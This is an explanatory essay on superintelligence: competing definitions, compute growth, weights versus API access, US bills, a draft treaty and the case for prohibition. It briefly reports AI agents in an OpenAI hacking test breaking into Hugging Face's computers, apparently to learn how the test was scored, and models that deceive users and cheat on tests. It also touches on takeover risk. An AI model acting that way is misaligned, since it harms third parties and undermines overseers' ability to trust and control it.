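# Superintelligence: what the term means, how soon it could arrive, and whether it should be centralised or widely distributed

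## Background: advanced AI and the people who control it

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at virtually all kinds of cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the definitions of both terms, mainly because they disagree about which humans to compare a machine with.

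No AI system is a superintelligence as of December 2026, but several leading AI companies say they are building one, and their chief executives argue in public about who should have it. They use words like "access" and "control" loosely. A company that has an advanced AI physically possesses a very large file of numbers and the computers to run it, and knowing this makes the argument easier to judge.

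### Models, training and compute

In AI, a model is a computer program that turns an input (a question, a photograph, some code) into an output. Engineers build it as a neural network, which has many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They set these strengths through training instead of writing out the rules the model follows. In each training step, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the target and adjusts the connections to reduce the error slightly. This step is repeated an enormous number of times.

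The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of experts, divides AI development into stages. Pre-training uses the most data and computing power. It runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over billions or trillions of examples, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, human raters or automatic checkers score the base model's outputs, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Automatic checking works best where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which is probably part of the reason AI has advanced so far in those fields.

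In AI, "compute" means chips and the infrastructure around them. Developers need compute to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. A model given more computing time per question can work through a problem in more steps. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this extra time and from post-training, and less from making models bigger. An organisation with more chips than its rivals therefore keeps its advantage after training ends, because it can run more copies of a model and give each copy longer to work.

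Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same review's estimate, and few organisations can afford it. Organisations that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier developers. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Better algorithms also let the same chips do more. Researchers therefore use the term effective compute for the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate its growth from the trends of the past decade. Each year, computation per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to about a third. Together these give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to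 a tenfold increase each year. They acknowledge that each factor is uncertain, that the errors compound, and that most published estimates are higher.

### Weights, and what their holder can do

The strengths of the connections are called the model's weights. Once training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them has copied the model.

Most people use AI through a website or through software that sends requests to an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. They use a system built around one or more models. GPT-5, for example, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such systems can include filters that block harmful requests and answers. A developer that offers its model as a service can monitor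 what people ask, refuse some requests, change the model overnight, close accounts, raise prices or shut out a competitor.

Someone who holds the model's weights needs no such permission. They can run the model on their own hardware without a filter, train it further for their own purposes (including to remove its refusals), and pass on copies that nobody can recall. They still need compute, so a thief with a very large model and a handful of chips is in a much weaker position than a government with the same model and a data centre.

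Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. According to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, these models give start-ups, researchers and smaller governments advanced capabilities without their having to pay to develop their own, and let independent experts check for biases and vulnerabilities. But a developer cannot take a release back. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it could not tell how doing so would affect society. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing AI in steps and learning from each one. GPT-2 was a weak model by present standards, so its harmless release provides little evidence about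 the release of a superintelligence.

The line between using a model and holding it is also less firm than it looks. Weights can leak or be stolen, and frontier developers have begun to accept delays to prevent this. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Others can also copy a model's abilities through the service itself. In a method called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", without needing access to the teacher's weights. Distillation cannot by itself move the frontier forward, since it requires a better model to imitate, but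 it helps followers catch up. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### Agents and alignment

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, whereas a chatbot answers and waits. An agent drafts a plan, runs a program or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses the next step. Developers make agents by adding software that gives a model a memory, a browser and a computer to operate. Thousands of agents can run on one set of weights at once, so a developer with enough chips can put something like a large workforce on a problem within hours. AI research is one such problem, and many of the shorter forecasts for superintelligence are based on the prospect of agents doing most of it.

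An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its designers or overseers intend. Training does not guarantee alignment, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and behaviour can score well without serving the purpose of the scoring. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Two months later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said there was not yet a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

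Even if someone finds a way to align a superintelligence, it would still matter whose intentions the system follows. Bengio and colleagues note that writers on misalignment variously mean the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A perfectly aligned superintelligence that takes orders from five people would do what those five people want. Solving alignment would therefore not settle who controls the system, and might make that question more pressing, since an obedient system is more useful to someone seeking power than an unreliable one.

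### From speculation to company goal

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because this would include designing machines, it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, extrapolated from decades of steady progress in computer hardware and forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. In *Superintelligence*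 (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people would struggle to control such a system and that it could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. His book drew wide attention to the danger. Companies then began using the word to describe their own plans. Meta named a new division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be using superintelligence "in the next few years". That April, Altman, who runs OpenAI, had written of a future in which either a handful of companies control superintelligence or people hold power in a decentralised way. Both men sell AI to the public and favour wide access, so their essays are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what is safe or likely.

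These companies' systems have already done things that most specialists would have thought decades away when Bostrom wrote. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude, working with a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Genewein and colleagues list other results from the same year: an AI-built proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft fixes. Agents now carry out long software projects and a growing part of AI research. They are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, which researchers call a jagged profile, and Bengio and colleagues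 caution that tests before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

### Why definition, timing and distribution belong together

Once a rule depends on the definition of superintelligence, whoever sets that definition also decides how early the question of control becomes urgent. For example, a treaty might forbid any one company to operate a superintelligence without outside supervision. If the word means a system better than the best individual expert at nearly everything, the ban would apply as soon as such a system exists. If it means a system better than an entire research field, the ban would apply later, perhaps years later, and in the meantime a single company could lawfully run an unsupervised machine that outperforms every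 person alive.

The faster AI progresses, the greater the advantage a developer gains from being a given amount of time ahead. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a developer that is *t* years ahead of its nearest rival has *g* to the power *t* times as much. At tenfold annual growth, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of about 3.2. If AI takes over much of AI research and growth rises to a hundredfold a year, the same lead amounts to a factor of ten. These figures assume that the rival's effective compute grows at the same rate. A leader that used its own unreleased models to speed up its research, while everyone else had only weaker ones, would extend its lead beyond six months.

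It is not known how much an advantage in effective compute increases an AI's ability. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in ability. If ability grows linearly, a leader would stay slightly ahead of many capable rivals. If it grows exponentially, the leader might soon have no rivals. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman raised a similar possibility with OpenAI's staff in October 2026, when he described three proposals for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out every competitor and "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on).

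How fast people expect AI to progress does not determine whether they should want it in few hands or many. Fast progress makes a careless or malicious user more dangerous, which is a reason to restrict access, but it also makes a sole owner more powerful, which is a reason not to. It also makes the wrong choice in either direction more harmful and leaves less time to correct it.

Restriction also has a natural time limit, at least for any fixed level of ability. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a given task falls fourfold each year, a rate they consider conservative, work that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. At that rate, abilities that only a frontier developer can afford now would reach small firms and then households within a decade, unless someone actively prevented it. Much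 of the dispute over distribution is therefore about how long developers should keep back their newest systems and what the rest of the world could do to prepare in the meantime.

How widely superintelligence is distributed also affects how soon it arrives. Companies in a race have reason to hurry, and one that pauses alone may lose its place. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published with OpenAI on 30 November 2026, credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added the same day that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. Such limits are hard to reconcile with competition, since they hold only if every frontier developer respects them, including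 those that are behind and would gain most from ignoring them. Developers and their governments would also have to agree on how to measure a machine's ability against that of people, and on which people to use, before anyone could enforce the limits.

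## How researchers define superintelligence

A definition of superintelligence that compares machines with people must specify which people, which tasks and how large a margin. Researchers have made these choices differently since the 1960s. Their thresholds range from the cleverest single person to an organisation of tens of thousands of experts, and some researchers have tried to define superintelligence without comparing machines with people at all.

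### The cleverest person

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because of the word "all", a machine that outdid every scientist, lawyer and engineer but was worse than a good comedian at writing jokes would not qualify. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on this strict wording, since a machine that surpassed people at nearly everything might still be poor at designing machines. But Good compared the machine with one person at a time, so it could meet his definition and still be less capable than a well-run laboratory.

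Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is a little less demanding. He describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect consists of (he mentions digital computers and cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not consider them intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

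Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition still compares the machine with "the best current human minds", and Bostrom concedes that it is vague, as Wilks (2019), a computer scientist and critic of the book, pointed out in a lecture. The other, quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, requires an intellect to exceed "the cognitive performance of humans" by a wide margin in almost every domain of interest. Readers who take "humans" to mean ordinary people will consider a machine superintelligent well before readers who take it to mean people like Einstein.

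### Speed, collective and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to that chapter, summarises three ways in which Bostrom said an intellect could be "super". A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A program that reasoned like a good mathematician, but ten thousand times as fast, would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, such as a million AI researchers who divide up the search for a new drug. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot, such as following a proof, which a chimpanzee could not do even if it thought a thousand times faster.

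The three forms suit different tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact online ten times sooner, but ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one. A large group does best when it can split a job into parts. Bostrom still thinks all three could eventually do the same things, because each could create the others.

Bostrom's collective form seems to conflict with his earlier refusal to count companies, but the difference is partly one of degree. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the collective form, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any human group so far. The difference also depends on how closely the members work together. Good (1962) had already noticed that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter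 of definition. This is a practical difficulty now that thousands of copies of one model can work on a problem together, because one person may count them as many ordinary AGIs and another as a single superintelligence.

All three forms are easier to imagine in a machine than in a person, because digital minds have advantages over brains. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimates that digital components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A machine made of these components would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because it might need many more steps to have the same thought.

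Copying may matter more than speed. Each new surgeon takes years to train, but an engineer can copy an AI, along with everything it has learned, as many times as the hardware allows. Genewein and colleagues add that the copies can share what they learn afterwards. Developers can use a record of one copy practising a task to train the others, or they can average the weight changes that each copy's experience would produce and apply that average to every copy. People have to put their experience into words to share it, which loses much of it. An AI can also read several books in seconds, move to better hardware and stop running for years without ageing.

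These advantages grow with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen. They allow that brains may have some advantages too, since analogue computation could in principle use less energy. They also cite N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and express so little information at a time, and that a machine without this bottleneck might never learn to do so.

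### A score for any agent

None of the definitions so far includes a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to provide one that does not mention humans at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics. The score of an agent π is

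Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is any rule that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a numerical reward. Both rules may involve chance. Chess against a particular opponent is an environment, and so is a game of guessing coin flips.

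V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that the total never exceed 1, so that no agent can earn an unlimited score in one environment. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward each time it switches between "up" and "down", and the available reward halves every round. An agent that always switches collects all of the available reward, and one that acts at random collects half of it on average.

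The set E contains every environment that respects this limit and is computable, meaning that a computer program could describe its behaviour. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty has less than a millionth.

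This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will score well, because simple environments have the most weight.

Breadth therefore counts for much more than depth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does extremely well at chess and badly at everything else, and the measure gives chess little weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and picks the best of them nine times out of ten. They could not say where a person would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory input,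 and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Without a known human score, the measure is difficult to use as a threshold for superintelligence.

The highest possible score on this scale belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. It begins by treating every computable environment μ as possible, with an initial weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because the score is the expected reward averaged over all the environments with those same initial weights, and AIXI maximises that average. A specialised chess program may well beat AIXI at chess, but AIXI will do better on average once the set of tasks is broad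 enough.

However, nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score. To be sure of K(μ), we would have to check whether any shorter program also describes the environment. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will eventually stop. The score depends on K, so it is uncomputable too, and so is AIXI, which needs the same weights to choose its actions. Even with those weights, AIXI's search through all possible futures would take far too long. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a program can get closer to the true value with more and more computation, but this does not easily yield a practical test.

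Legg and Hutter defend their definition by arguing that it need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they used a fixed list of checks instead, someone could construct an orderly sequence that passed them all. AI benchmarks have the same weakness, since a developer can train a model to do well on a known list of tasks.

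The choice of weights is harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Changing the computer changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even ten bits can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice, and use the score only as a loose guide to what "more intelligent" means.

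### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) returns to measuring machines against people, but divides the scale into steps. It rates a system on how well it performs and on whether it is narrow or general. The performance levels are as follows.

| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | none |
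| 1 | Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than all humans |

Under this scheme, a general system at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. A program that only plays Go can also reach a high level, but it counts as a narrow system. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six principles behind the scheme. One is to judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, and another is to judge its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The tasks used to judge systems include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

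A system only slightly better than the best person at every task would reach level 5, whereas Good's machine had to be far better. The steps between levels are also uneven. Among a million skilled adults, ten thousand are in the top one per cent, and the weakest of them may be far less skilled than the best, so the step from level 4 to level 5 could be the longest on the scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality as well, by how many kinds of task a system has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this as a correction to Morris and colleagues, who allow only "narrow" and "general". Finer grades help describe a system that is excellent at most things and poor at a few, which fits neither label well, but they do not settle how to test a system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the levels as a first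 step, and says that researchers still struggle to communicate progress, and policymakers to design rules, because of a lack of empirical grounding.

### A research field, beaten in a year

Morris and colleagues compare a machine with individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations, partly to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins. In their definition, an ASI outperforms large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

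They compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The ASI must reliably do better than the experts within one year. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work over the decade, roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

The definition sets a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would otherwise keep raising the standard. If the experts could use any technology, they could build an ASI and use it to solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as superhuman. The experts can still use the tools available at that date. Chess programs could already beat the world's best players in 2010, so a machine would have to outplay those programs to beat the experts at chess.

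Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system would be an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. They objected that this sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one. If people can use AI to extend their own abilities, they may still add something useful to systems that are already far beyond any human organisation. They also considered the name misleading. People would be far from obsolete even if they had no more thinking to contribute, because someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

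They acknowledge that nobody could in practice run the comparison their definition requires, because each problem would take tens of thousands of experts a decade. They also think that a person who gave an ASI only mundane tasks would not recognise it as one.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a test of originality rather than scale. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, finding new ideas within an established way of thinking, and creating a new way of thinking. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the third may be the hallmark of ASI. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. This test would cost less than employing a research field, but it covers only one kind of achievement, and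 keeping every trace of later physics out of the training data would be hard.

### Speed of learning instead of human level

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think human level is the wrong yardstick because they do not believe human intelligence is general. They argue that people are good at what evolution prepared them for, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess compared with the best computers. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) made a similar case, on the grounds that there are tasks no human can learn.

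Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the dispute is about whether "general" should describe what a mind could do in principle or what it can do with the resources it has.

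Their replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. By this measure, a system that speaks no languages but can master any of them in a day ranks above one that speaks a hundred but cannot learn another.

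The proposal still partly depends on human ability, since a system must exceed people at everything people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues do not say how fast a system must learn, and measuring that speed requires choosing a skill and a standard for having learned it. They also leave "utility" undefined. They say it could mean economic value or social agreement, but they treat the choice as a separate question. A regulator would have to make that choice before applying the definition.

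They would probably say that the DeepMind definition is infeasible, since they say the same of Legg and Hutter's. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. A system that spreads finite resources over endless tasks will perform worse than specialised systems, and they see no reason why an AI that predicts how proteins fold should also fold laundry.

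Genewein and colleagues have a good answer to this. The theorem treats all possible problems alike, but the Legg–Hutter score gives simpler problems more weight, and with those weights some agents do better than others on average. Genewein and colleagues also limit their definition to tasks of human interest, which is similar to requiring "utility" and about as vague. And an ASI made of millions of copies could train some of them as specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts, so the two sides disagree less about proteins and laundry than they first appear to.

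It is also only partly fair to say that Legg and Hutter reward ability and neglect adaptability. An agent in their scheme starts without knowing which environment it is in and misses out on reward until it finds out, so a slow learner scores badly.

Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is easier to measure, because researchers can time how long a system takes to learn an unfamiliar game but can't assemble the experts of 2010 for ten years. The DeepMind authors could reply that learning many small tasks quickly is weak evidence that a system can outdo a research field. That seems right to the extent that a hard research problem takes more than a series of quickly learned skills. A system's speed of learning could serve as an early warning for someone deciding who should control it, since a fast learner may soon be able to do things that no test of its present abilities would reveal.

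### What superintelligence would not be able to do

Under all of these definitions, a superintelligence could still be ignorant of many things and unable to do many others. Even AIXI has to learn about its environment by observing it, and it makes mistakes while it learns. Instruments have finite precision, so a system may be unable to measure some of what it needs to make a prediction. Genewein and colleagues also list physical limits: no signal travels faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and building things takes time and materials.

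Experiments particularly constrain how fast a system can work. It can save time by simulating an experiment if the simulation is accurate enough, but otherwise it has to wait for chemicals to react and organisms to grow. The requirement that an ASI finish in a tenth of the time therefore can't apply literally to every task. For example, an ASI couldn't answer a medical question in one year if the only way to answer it is to follow patients for ten.

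Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do. No machine can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and some problems that a computer could solve in principle would take impossibly long. Genewein and colleagues do not expect even an ASI to play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search through too many positions.

Such limits are a poor guide to what an ASI could achieve in practice, because a good approximation is often enough. Chess programs beat every human player despite being far from provably perfect. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. They suspect that for many problems, the only way to learn whether a good shortcut exists is to find one and run it.

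## Definitions in laws, treaties and public statements

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to tell companies what they may not build, so they need a testable definition, which researchers can do without. Since 2025, campaigners, members of the US Congress and the drafters of a proposed treaty have all tried to define it. Some define it by how well it performs compared with people, as researchers usually do, and others by the harm it could cause.

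### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by performance, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The signatories want to prohibit the development of such AI until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

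The Statement has no legal force. Its brevity makes it easy to sign, but a government that adopted it would have to decide which scientists count towards a consensus, and whether public buy-in means a referendum, a vote in parliament or a favourable opinion poll.

### Two bills in the US Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, is a bill that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under its definition, an AI is an artificial superintelligence if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

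- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

This definition combines performance with danger. The performance requirement is low by researchers' standards, since a system that only matched people on most tasks would meet it, and the bill does not specify which people.

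However, S. 2938 would not ban superintelligence, and a developer's duties under it depend on the computing power used in training, not on this definition. Anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or that deployed a system (which includes publishing its weights) without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

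The definition of superintelligence matters only for the department's own work. Officials would assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's introduction and same-day referral to a Senate committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

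*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. The bill's summary defines this as AI that meets either of two criteria: it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

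Much of the wording resembles S. 2938, but two small changes make the definition much wider. "Most" domains has become "a broad range", and a system no longer needs to meet every condition. An AI that matched people at many kinds of office work would fall under the ban even if it could not act autonomously or modify itself. The sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a higher bar. The difference matters because a person could face up to 20 years in prison and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

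The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, they called it forthcoming. It is not law, and in early December Sanders was still calling on Congress to act.

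### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, wrote a full draft of an international agreement. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of destroying humanity. In its first article, each country promises not to develop or deploy one "by any means". Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build one, each country also promises to prevent work that "materially advances toward" it.

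Inspectors would therefore never have to prove that a particular system could destroy humanity. They would enforce limits on training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the figure at which S. 2938 would only require testing. It is also below the computation used to train some models that existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

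A limit on computation would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use the same threefold yearly gain as Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over four years, so its developer could train it without breaking the limit. Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, though Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

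The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. Members would use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or refused to join. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could go further and disrupt a project. The draft is a proposal by researchers, who acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The case for and against prohibition

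The debate over who should have superintelligence is usually about whether to centralise it or distribute it widely. Supporters of prohibition say nobody should have it, at least for now.

Scher and colleagues base their main argument on the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Developers cannot read a model's goals from its weights or set them by hand, and current models still deceive users and cheat on tests despite efforts to prevent this. If a misaligned superintelligence took power from people, they might never get it back, so developers could not learn from the mistake. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. They want the halt to cover everyone because stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

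The 10 per cent figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such estimates cannot be checked against past cases, because no superintelligence has existed. But the argument does not depend on a precise number, because a much smaller chance of extinction would still justify considerable caution.

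Prohibition also appeals to people who worry more about power than about alignment. Scher and colleagues expect that, as things stand, between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence. Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Casar complains that the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. In their press release, they also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or delay development if safety fell behind, and accuse the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

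Opponents worry that a ban would give the lead to a rival. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. President Trump said in November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country "in a deep second position" (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). This objection is stronger against Sanders and Casar's bill than against the treaty, because the bill would bind American companies at once but only commit the government to seeking agreements with other countries.

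A global ban would have to work even if some countries tried to cheat. The chips needed for a frontier model are hard to hide, but a government might still manage it, and the drafters admit that they cannot predict how well their safeguards would work. If one country secretly broke a ban that everyone else obeyed, it could become the only country with a superintelligence, which might be worse than the race the ban was meant to prevent.

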